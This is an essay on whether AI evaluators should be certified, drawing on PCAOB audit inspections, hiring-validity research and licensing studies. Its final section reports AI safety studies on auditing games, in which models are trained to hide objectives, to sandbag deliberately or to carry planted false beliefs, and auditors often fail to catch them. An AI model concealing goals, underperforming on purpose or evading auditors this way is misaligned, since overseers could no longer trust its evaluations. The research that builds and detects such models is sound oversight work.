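There is no agreement on who should do the certifying, and many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed nominated their own organisation. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) predicts that several certifiers will compete for fees and may lower the quality of training and assessment to be cheaper and faster. It gives no example of an AI certifier doing this, though the president of a forensic test provider has acknowledged similar pressure. The paper proposes that policymakers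 set a minimum standard, so its argument is against unregulated credentials more than credentials in general.

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warns in its work on AI accountability that credentialing could artificially limit the supply of evaluators if it is too strict or controlled by too few organizations. Independence rules shrink the pool further, because many of the people who know most about advanced models own shares in the companies that build them. NTIA suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Such openness would help experts who read the audit, but few clients could use the information, and much of the evidence is confidential.

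Even a highly skilled auditor cannot make up for an audit that measures the wrong thing. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. The audits calculate a ratio that compares how a tool treats different groups, and better-qualified auditors would calculate the same ratio. According to one of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed, the audits ignore how accurate the tool is, so a tool could pass while choosing poor candidates from every group. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

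### Pressure from whoever pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an employee at one agency doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI developers to treat their auditors the same way.

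The doubting employee in this story was good at the job, and the bank got its rating anyway. A harder exam for analysts would not have helped, because an agency that refused to give the rating would have lost business at once. The penalties for lax ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. Scholl thinks penalties in accounting are also too weak. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a $745,000 fine.

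His example also counts against certifying firms, because the government had certified the rating agencies themselves, and Scholl's actual target is the licensing of whole organisations as IVOs. Certifying Keller's employer instead of Keller would leave the employer with the same reason to please its clients. One remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that developers cannot choose lenient ones. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that supporters of IVOs expect to improve testing methods. Losing that competition may be worthwhile if firms would otherwise compete by being lenient.

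Brundage and colleagues also think that even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the hope of more work may still influence the auditor. They want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet here because so few companies build the most advanced models. Even a firm with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. Independence rules like California's help, but some of those who advised NTIA cautioned that a formally independent auditor can still end up serving the interests of the company it audits.

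Evaluators and developers can have social circles and views in common, which worries Kalkar and colleagues, as well as financial ties. An evaluator who thinks like the developer may overlook the same dangers in good faith, and neither a skills test nor a licence for the firm would reveal this. An outsider who examined the finished audit might notice what it left out.

### How the PCAOB inspects financial audits

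American accounting already has a body that examines finished audits. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every year it inspects the firms that audit at least 100 listed companies, and it inspects firms that audit fewer at least every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They chose 48 based on risk, for instance because the accounts seemed more likely to contain a serious error. They chose another 12 at random so that the firm could not predict every choice. A special team picked the other four to study current risks and emerging topics. Inspectors read only part of each audit and concentrated on the difficult areas.

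The public part of the report sorts deficiencies into three groups:

- Part I.A covers audits in which the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules.
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence.

Part I.A covers the most serious deficiencies, and the usual "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits that appear in it. Deloitte had three audits there in 2025, about 5% of those inspected. In one, its auditors had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue. The PCAOB also criticises the firm's wider quality controls in the report, but must keep those criticisms private unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

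A Part I.A deficiency doesn't always mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books. An inspector of AI evaluations who read only Keller's files would have the same difficulty. The files might show that she tried only one wording of each question, which is a clear failing, but not whether the model had a fault she missed.

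The rate is also a poor guide to a typical audit, because inspectors expected most of the audits in the sample to be risky. None of the 24 Deloitte audits that they picked at random in 2024 and 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if one in ten of the firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about 8% of the time.

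PCAOB staff put the Part I.A deficiency rate across all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had lower rates of 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The PCAOB warns against simple comparisons between firms or years. Still, accountants at all six firms work under the same licensing system, so the gap probably reflects the firms, their clients or the inspectors' choices more than the licence.

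### A sudden improvement and a weaker inspector

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance alone explains their improvement in the last year at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%.

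Ruling out chance still leaves several possible explanations. The firms may have improved, the inspectors may have chosen different audits, or the regulator may have become more lenient. At Deloitte, at least, the mix of risk-based and random selections hardly changed. Kramer suspects leniency but admits he is speculating about a private process. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and outsiders cannot see which ones the board dropped.

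His suspicion has some basis in recent politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of its members and required staff cuts. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019 (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). His career gives him detailed knowledge of auditing, but it also illustrates how hard it is to find an experienced inspector with no ties to the firms.

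Logothetis wants the board to shift the focus of its inspections to each firm's system for controlling quality. In PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, he argues that bad audits often result from problems in the firm, such as poor training, weak supervision or too few staff. He hopes to begin a pilot in 2027 and complete the change in 2028. Inspectors would still review some individual audits, mainly to check how the system works in practice, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*.

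The standard behind this plan takes effect on December 15, 2026. In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that, among other changes, drop a requirement for an external quality-control function. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved them on November 2.

Inspecting a firm's procedures could catch a problem before it affects many audits, but procedures can be impressive only on paper. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". An inspector who checks procedures instead of finished audits risks being misled in the same way, and gives up some of the evidence that made inspection attractive.

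### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for audits of the most advanced AI developers. It would be a nonprofit that sets standards for auditors, checks whether they comply, and can fine them or revoke their accreditation. To limit capture, a significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing industry, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Because setting up the body may take years, they ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality in the meantime.

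They also suggest having a second auditor repeat the audit with equivalent access. If Keller's firm had reported that a model could not help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, another firm would test the same version of the model to check that conclusion. This is more demanding than an ordinary PCAOB inspection because the second auditor examines the model as well as the first auditor's notes. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order a similar check.

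A second auditor can check an audit only if the first has recorded the procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail to follow. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor could find a weak result and then decide it had never been important. The developer would have to keep the original version of the model available, which may be inconvenient if it has since released a new one.

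Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors as one possible measure of audit quality, but low agreement doesn't always mean the audits were poor. Suppose 100 models each have one serious fault, and any team finds such a fault 70% of the time. If two teams' mistakes are unrelated, both will find the fault in 49 models, only one will find it in 42, and both will miss it in 9. The 42 disagreements lower the measured agreement, but each one exposes a fault that a single audit might have missed.

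Now suppose that the two teams learned the same methods and always miss the same 30 faults. They will agree about every model, and nobody will discover those faults. This pair has a perfect agreement score but protects the public much less than the first pair. A body that repeats audits should therefore choose second auditors with different backgrounds and methods, which is harder if evaluators mostly belong to the same circles. When the teams disagree, the second team can settle the matter by reproducing a fault, but not by reporting that it found none.

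Repeating an audit roughly doubles its cost and takes a second team of scarce experts. An oversight body could afford to repeat only some audits, chosen partly at random so that no firm could be sure its own wouldn't be repeated.

### What inspection still needs from credentials

An inspection is a test of performance. The PCAOB's inspectors judge real work against a standard, much as Oregon's examiners judge a lawyer's portfolio, but the inspectors choose the work and the result goes on the firm's record. The sceptics are therefore closer to the supporters of performance tests than they may sound. The two groups disagree about when to check work and whose record the result should go on.

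American accounting also uses inspection alongside personal credentials. Fathom lists the accountant's licence and the PCAOB as parts of the same system. The 39% deficiency rate in 2024 shows that a licence does not guarantee a well-supported audit, but we can't tell from it how much worse unlicensed accountants would have done. Brundage and colleagues also combine the two by proposing to accredit firms partly on whether their staff hold credentials. Governments could then require that accreditation from any firm whose audits they rely on when buying AI.

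Firm-level checks have an advantage when several people share the work. If two auditors each test part of a model and nobody tests how the parts interact, an inspector can hold the firm responsible without deciding which auditor was at fault. That gives the firm a reason to train and test its own staff. But somebody in the firm still has to decide whether an auditor is ready to lead an audit, and an auditor who changes jobs can't take the firm's good record with her.

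Inspection also comes too late for a firm's first audit. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections covered audits of financial years that generally ended in 2024, and it published its reports on the largest firms on August 13, 2026, more than 19 months after financial years ending in December 2024. An AI developer could release and replace a model in that time, and a client choosing a new audit firm would have no inspection results to consult. An inspector could watch or repeat a new firm's first audit before anyone relied on it, though this might delay the model's release.

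Small firms would take longer to assess, even after they had completed some audits. If a fifth of a firm's audits are deficient and an inspector reviews five at random, there is about a 33% chance that all five will be sound. A firm that does only a handful of audits a year could therefore look reliable for some time.

The oversight body would also need inspectors who can recognise a weak evaluation, and they would be as scarce as inspectors of courses. Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit partly because it could pay more than a government agency. Higher pay would help attract candidates, but the body would still have to work out which ones were competent. It might use a practical test like Keller's, which would be much cheaper to run for a few dozen inspectors than for every evaluator in the field.

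## Do training and qualifications predict good work?

No published study appears to test whether people with an AI audit credential or an AI safety course behind them produce better evaluations than people without one. The best evidence comes from other occupations, where years of study and years of experience mostly predict performance weakly. Good marks in closely relevant courses seem to predict it about as well as a practical test.

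### What a correlation means for a certifier

Psychologists who study hiring express how well something predicts job performance as a correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that the predictor is useless, and 1 means that it ranks people perfectly. The values in between are hard to picture, but a formula helps. Suppose a certifier ranks 100 evaluators by years of experience and certifies the top 50. If experience and performance are both normally distributed (and jointly so), the share of those 50 who are also in the better half at the job itself is:

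1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. With r = 0 the formula gives 50%, the same as choosing at random. With r = 0.10 it gives 53%, and with r = 0.33 it gives 61%. If a certifier picked 50 evaluators, about 27 would be above the median using the weaker predictor and about 30 using the stronger. Both are small improvements over chance, but a predictor that takes almost no effort to check, such as a degree, may still be worth using.

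### Degrees, experience and tests in hiring research

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees, and its figures were the standard for decades. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) revised many of them, mostly downwards. The table shows the four predictors most like the options open to a certifier of AI evaluators. A work sample is a hands-on test of part of the job, such as repairing a faulty motor. The last column applies the formula to the newer figure where there is one.

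| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Above-median workers among the half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not re-estimated | 53% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |

Practical tests and knowledge exams both predict performance much better than education or experience does. This favours testing people, but it doesn't favour practical tests over knowledge exams. Knowledge exams did slightly better, which counts against dismissing multiple-choice exams as tests of memory. The gap is small, though, and the two figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that knowledge exams are better.

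The 0.40 correlation applies only to tests written for the specific job. Across all 164 studies of knowledge tests, including those that tested knowledge irrelevant to the job, the correlation before any adjustment was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the job-specific tests. An exam for AI evaluators would have less settled knowledge to draw on than an exam for chemists, and most existing AI credentials test knowledge of standards and governance, which is only part of the job.

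Schmidt and Hunter's figures also bear on whether to require both kinds of evidence. They estimated that a test of general mental ability alone had a correlation of 0.51 with job performance. Adding years of experience raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding years of education instead raised it to 0.52. They thought even the gain from education was probably an overestimate. Later estimates of the 0.51 are much lower, so the exact figures no longer hold, but the results give little reason to think that counting years of experience or education adds much to a good test.

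### Why the figures fell, and what critics replied

Newer data explain the two most important drops in the table. The old figure for work samples came from a review that predated meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. The new figure comes from a meta-analysis of 54 studies of 10,469 people.

Older studies of experience mostly tested whether employees who had spent longer in their current job did it better. But an employer or certifier needs to know whether experience gained beforehand helps. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, found a correlation of 0.06 between prehire experience and job performance across 44 samples and 11,785 workers. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised it to just 0.07. Prehire experience predicted performance somewhat better when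 people had just started a new job, though this finding rests on few studies.

Sackett and colleagues are better known for a statistical argument, which explains why the correlations for some other predictors fell. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees will all have similar scores, so the scores will explain little of the difference in their work, even if the test was very useful for choosing among the applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upwards to allow for it.

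The adjustment was too large for most of the studies. As *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains, researchers usually estimated it from studies of applicants, where range restriction can be large because the employer may have used the test for hiring. They then applied it to every study. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, whom the firm had nearly always hired on other grounds. If a firm hires the top-scoring half of applicants on the test, the spread of scores among its staff falls by 40%, but if it hires on something else that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread usually falls by 10% or less.

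The raw correlation between job knowledge test scores and performance ratings was 0.31, and correcting for the imprecision of the ratings raised it to 0.40. The original meta-analysis then assumed that firms had used the test to hire half of their applicants, which raised the figure to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues found no evidence for that assumption and kept 0.40.

Critics think the revision went too far in the other direction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that making no adjustment when the information needed to measure range restriction is missing amounts to assuming there is none. They also point out that restriction tends to be greater for tests of mental ability than for personality tests. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national data, then reduce that estimate because people who apply for the same job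 resemble one another.

In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett and colleagues support adjusting for range restriction whenever the information needed to do so exists. They accept that restriction can be severe among existing employees, such as when the firm hired very few of its applicants, but consider such cases uncommon.

This dispute hardly affects the choice between training and testing, though it matters a good deal for mental ability tests. Sackett and colleagues also recalculated the figures using the most range restriction they found plausible. Work samples rose from 0.33 to 0.36, job knowledge tests from 0.40 to 0.44, and experience from 0.07 to 0.08. Even if the critics are right that these adjustments are too small, only an enormous one would make years of experience a good predictor.

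A more serious limitation for AI evaluation is that most of these studies measured performance by asking supervisors. A supervisor can usually see whether a welder's joints hold, but Keller's supervisor may not know which faults she missed, and might give a higher rating to a colleague who writes confident reports. The measure seems to matter for education in particular. *Does education level matter?*, a 2009 blog post on personnel testing, summarises a meta-analysis by Ng and Feldman of nearly 300 studies. Education correlated at 0.09 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.24 with objective measures of performance, or 53% and 58% by the formula. Ng and Feldman thought this justified using education to screen applicants, while the blog's author thought employers had better methods. Both views are defensible, since a degree is easy to check but a correlation of 0.24 is still lower than those for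 the two kinds of test.

### Relevant courses predict better than years of study

Counting years of education doesn't distinguish a physics degree from a history degree, or a top student from one who barely passed. Supporters of training can fairly say that they want something more specific, and some evidence supports them.

*Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) pooled 114 samples that compared academic results with later job performance. The average correlation was 0.21, or 57% in the terms used above. Correlations were in the 0.30s and 0.40s, or roughly 60% to 66%, for results in courses closely related to the job, including practical classes that assess students on the behaviour the job requires. These are about as high as the correlations for work samples and job knowledge tests.

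This is probably the best evidence that a certifier could rely on a course. However, it concerns how well students did, which a certificate of completion doesn't record. If Keller finished near the top of a practical course on finding hidden faults, a client would learn more from her mark than from her certificate. Wisconsin's diploma privilege requires a minimum C average, which shows only a little about how well a graduate did. The studies also compare students with one another, so they can't show whether the course made anyone better. The best students may have been good at the work before they enrolled.

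Marks in a practical class also reflect demonstrated performance, since a teacher has watched the student do the task. The assessment seems to be the part of a course that predicts good work, which makes the distinction between qualifications and demonstrated performance somewhat less clear.

Something similar may be true of experience. Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of only 0.11 for awarding applicants points for their training and experience. They report 0.45 for asking applicants to describe their best relevant achievements and scoring the answers against a scale. Under the second method, Keller would get no credit for two years at a testing firm, but some for describing how she discovered that a model was sandbagging.

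The evidence for the second figure is much weaker than it looks. Sackett and colleagues traced it to five studies in a 1979 technical report that they could not find, and they left the figure out of their comparison. The idea is still plausible, and a certifier could test it cheaply. But applicants might exaggerate, and someone would have to check their claims with former employers.

### Certified and uncertified teachers in New York

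Hiring studies compare individuals, but a certifier also needs to know whether people who met a training requirement do better, as a group, than people who didn't. New York City was an unusually good place to test this because it could not recruit enough certified teachers. Of the more than 50,000 teachers it hired between the school years 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, 46% had ordinary certification, 34% had none, and 20% came through alternative routes. Ordinary certification generally required one or two years in an approved education programme.

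Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, used six years of maths and reading scores for children in grades four to eight to compare classes taught by different kinds of teacher. They allowed for each child's earlier scores and family poverty, the make-up of the class and school, and the teacher's experience. In maths, they found no difference between the classes of certified and uncertified teachers. The largest gap in pupils' scores between certified teachers and any other group was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

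Individual teachers differed far more. Among elementary school maths teachers, the best quarter raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Kane and colleagues conclude that a teacher's results in the first two years predict future effectiveness better than certification does. Teachers did improve over their first few years.

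The New York City Teaching Fellows programme, one of the alternative routes, resembles a possible scheme for AI evaluators. It offered places to about a quarter of its applicants, after an interview that included teaching a short lesson. Those who accepted trained for seven weeks before taking over a class and continued studying while they worked. Their pupils did as well in maths as those of certified teachers and 0.01 standard deviations worse in reading. Careful selection and a short course thus did about as well as a much longer course, though fellows also had to pass the state's certification exams.

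Kane and colleagues did not assign teachers to classes at random. Uncertified teachers were more likely to work in schools with low pass rates, and the researchers could adjust for many differences between schools but not all. Some uncertified teachers may also have completed part of the usual training. These problems could hide a modest benefit from certification, but they would have to be severe to hide one as large as the gap between good and bad teachers.

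### A fifth year of study for accountants

Accounting is closer to AI auditing, and states changed its main training requirement at different times. American accountants once needed 120 credit hours of college study, or about four years, for a licence. Florida began to require 150 hours in 1983, and by 2016 every other state had followed. The profession's national body said the extra year would improve audit quality.

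In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) used the staggered dates to separate the effect of the rule from other changes. The number of first-time candidates for the licensing exam fell by 15%. The rule reduced both the number who passed all four parts at one sitting and the number who failed all four, so the public lost able candidates as well as weak ones. Able candidates may have been put off because they had good alternatives to a fifth year of study.

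To see whether the rule improved those who remained, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 licensed accountants in 11 states. Those who had qualified under the 150-hour rule were not promoted significantly faster than the others and did not stay significantly longer at their firms. They left public accounting at about the same rate, and they described their jobs in writing that was no better.

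The result is weaker evidence against training than it first appears, because most states did not require the additional 30 hours to be in accounting or business. It is therefore better evidence about the value of more education in general than about the value of a course in auditing. Accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, although ambitious people may be more likely to take a master's.

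Barrios also measured accountants' careers rather than mistakes in their audits. He found that the career measures tended to go with better audit outcomes at the state level, but an accountant can be promoted for bringing in clients. He warns that his failure to find an improvement doesn't prove there was none.

Both groups had to pass the same national exam, so the study comes close to measuring what a training requirement adds to a test. The rule clearly reduced the number of able candidates, and Barrios found no benefit from it.

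The number of new candidates fell 13% more among minorities than among others, according to *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023). The pattern of parental income and financial aid suggests that the price of the extra year was the reason. This would be a particular concern for a field that already draws its evaluators from a narrow group.

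At least half the states are now creating routes that let candidates substitute experience for the extra credits, according to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants?*. If the hiring research applies here, experience and credits are both weak predictors of good work. The change may still be sensible, because candidates can earn a salary while gaining experience instead of paying tuition for credits.

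### Doctors who choose to certify

Supporters of qualifications often cite medicine. Some studies of American doctors have found that patients do better when their doctor is board-certified in a specialty, while others have found no difference. Even the favourable studies are hard to interpret, because certification is voluntary and the doctors who seek it may already have been better. Certified doctors may also work in better hospitals or treat patients who are less ill.

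An invented example shows how large the first effect could be. Suppose half of all doctors are careful and lose 8% of their heart patients, while the other half, who are less careful, lose 12%. If 90% of the careful doctors and 60% of the others become certified, certified doctors will lose 9.6% of their patients and uncertified doctors 11.2%. The death rate is about a seventh lower among certified doctors' patients, even though certification has not changed how anyone practises.

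A patient in this example should still choose a certified doctor, since the certificate is a sign of carefulness. But a government that made the certificate compulsory might gain nothing. If every doctor got one, they would still lose 10% of their patients on average, and patients could no longer use the certificate to identify careful doctors. Evidence that a voluntary credential predicts good work therefore helps clients choose an evaluator, but it is a poor argument for requiring the credential by law.

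Specialty certification also comes after years of supervised residency and a specialty exam. Comparing certified doctors with other doctors can't show which of these, if any, accounts for a difference between them. So even a clear benefit would be evidence for the whole sequence, not for the coursework alone.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who had already passed some earlier selection. Schmidt and Hunter stress that their figures for education describe people who had applied for a particular job. Few people with no knowledge of chemistry apply to be chemists, so the studies can't show how badly such people would do. Similarly, if almost every would-be AI evaluator has a technical degree, the degree will not help a certifier choose among them, but someone who has never studied statistics might still be unable to do the work. The evidence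 is a much stronger argument against requiring ever more years of training than against requiring a modest minimum.

The weak link between experience and performance in other fields also counts against the minimum years of work that PECB and ISO/IEC 42006 require of auditors. If the link is as weak in AI auditing, such rules mainly exclude people like Keller and give clients little information about those who qualify. The evidence doesn't count against the ISO/IEC 42006 requirement that a senior auditor supervise and evaluate the candidate, because the studies measured how much experience people had and did not record whether anyone had checked it.

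Because the work is new, there are few good textbooks and people learn most of the job by doing it, so experience may matter more than usual. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' finding that experience helps somewhat more at the start of a new job slightly supports this. But experience may also matter less than usual, because much of what counts as experience in a new field comes from neighbouring ones such as IT audit. The low figure even for relevant experience supports this possibility.

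Teaching people to keep secrets and declare conflicts of interest was among the better reasons for requiring a course. None of the studies measured whether people did either, so the low correlations with job performance don't weaken that reason.

A certifier could settle some of this itself. If a course in AI evaluation had more qualified applicants than places, the certifier could choose among them by lottery, then give both the winners and the losers a test like Keller's nine models. The lottery would keep differences in who chooses to enrol from skewing the comparison. To compare people in real work, a certifier could assign evaluation contracts at random, so that neither group tended to get easier models. *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness*, by Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues, used this approach in Los Angeles, where classes had been assigned at random to applicants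 for a teaching credential and to other teachers.

The size of the field limits what such studies could find. A researcher would need about 70 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10. A certifier could therefore learn fairly soon whether a predictor is as good as a typical work sample, but telling a slightly useful qualification from a useless one may take many years.

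## Can a test tell strong evaluators from weak ones?

Ruth Keller, the hypothetical candidate, had ten days to examine nine AI models, some with planted faults. Such a test is worth running only if good evaluators reliably score higher on it than bad ones. AI researchers have run several similar exercises, but none gave each person enough cases to show who was better. Medicine has much more experience of testing people this way, and its results suggest that a test can identify weak practitioners if it has many cases and the faults are fairly rare and hard to find.

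### Auditing games as exams

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, and then to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the other three could also inspect its internals and its training data.

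If this game had been an exam, three teams would have passed and one would have failed. But the fourth team might have succeeded with the same access as the others, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill. The game also can't show which members of the winning teams would have found the flaw alone.

A later game included sound models, which makes it closer to Keller's test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The other three were sound but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. To win outright, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the sound models. They also had to support each accusation with evidence a referee could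 follow.

After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly and had wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Labelling all five as sound would have got three right. The team had prepared its methods in advance and played a practice game, so lack of preparation is not an obvious explanation. If specialists do this badly, an exam of the same difficulty might fail nearly everyone, and would then separate candidates no better than one that everyone passes. Taylor and colleagues studied only one team, so they could not estimate how often evaluators in general would detect sandbagging.

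*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 auditors who worked separately. They examined records of research projects rather than models, and a researcher had sabotaged about half of the projects. Each auditor examined one to ten records and spent 90 minutes on each. Their average Brier score, the measure of stated confidence used in Keller's test, was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

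Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, individual averages ranged from 0.184 to 0.388. This wide range may not reflect differences in skill, because some people got harder records than others, and a few lucky or unlucky guesses can move an average over so few cases. Shenoy and colleagues do not treat the differences as reliable. People with more experience in machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better, although only 15 of those with a usable score described their experience.

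Tools can matter as much as the person using them. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had the same AI agent investigate all of them. With ordinary chat access alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, and one tool lowered it to 22.3%, apparently by producing false leads. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, its success rate ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of model to 51.3% on the easiest.

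The auditor was the same throughout, so none of this variation came from a difference in skill. If two human candidates had used different tools on different models, a certifier could easily have mistaken the weaker one for the stronger. To compare people fairly, a certifier has to give them the same tools and access, make them work alone, and use models of similar difficulty. But most evaluators work in teams and choose their own tools, and such a test would not show how well a candidate does these things.

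Reusing the models is difficult too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that people cannot play an auditing game again once they know the answer. If candidates talk to one another, the provider may have to replace each model after a single round of exams.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Natural faults arise unintentionally in ordinary training. To plant a fault, an examiner usually trains a finished model further on material chosen for the purpose, and this can leave traces. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes planting false beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents. Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed them. A candidate who knew to ask this question could pass without being able to find anything else.

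*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the method of planting a fault affects how easily it can be found. The researchers used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could detect the quirk from a model's internals still varied a great deal. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. This suggests that a candidate's score on conventionally planted faults may overstate their ability to find natural ones.

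Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to investigate. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the extra training often damages other abilities. Some models repeated themselves in ordinary conversation, and one set answered only yes or no and would not explain their decisions. In two published collections, one tool for reading a model's internals worked better on the less damaged models. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking, before using such a model, that it reliably shows the planted behaviour, that its general abilities are intact, and that its reasoning and internal activity look natural.

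Planted faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the sandbagging game may have been unusually hard to catch, because their makers were trying to defeat the team testing them. Most of this research used automated tools or AI investigators, and human evaluators might be less affected by how a fault was planted. A certifier could find out by checking whether the same candidates do well on faults planted in different ways.

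Real mistakes are another source of test material. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents errors in its own audit of five safety benchmarks, each of which would have materially changed the main findings if nobody had caught it. An examiner could give Keller the records of an evaluation like that one and ask what went wrong. Collected mistakes have their own bias, though, because they include only the ones somebody found.

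### How many cases a fair test needs

Even with realistic faults, luck affects the result of a short test. Suppose a candidate finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least k out of n faults is:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j faults out of n. If passing requires finding at least 8 of 10 faults, an evaluator who finds 90% of faults passes 93% of the time. One who finds only 70%, missing three times as many, passes 38% of the time. With 30 faults and a pass mark of 25, the strong evaluator's chance of passing is again 93%, but the weak one's falls to 8%.

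Luck affects the number of false alarms too. The table assumes that the strong evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound models and the weak one 20%.

| Part of the test | Pass mark | Strong evaluator passes | Weak evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty models | At least 8 found | 93% | 38% |
| 30 faulty models | At least 25 found | 93% | 8% |
| 10 sound models | At most 1 flagged | 91% | 38% |
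| 30 sound models | At most 3 flagged | 94% | 12% |

If candidates must pass both short parts, the strong evaluator passes about 85% of the time and the weak one 14%. With both long parts, the figures are 87% and 1%. The short version is worse at screening out candidates who are weak in only one respect. Someone who finds 70% of faults but rarely raises a false alarm would pass it 35% of the time.

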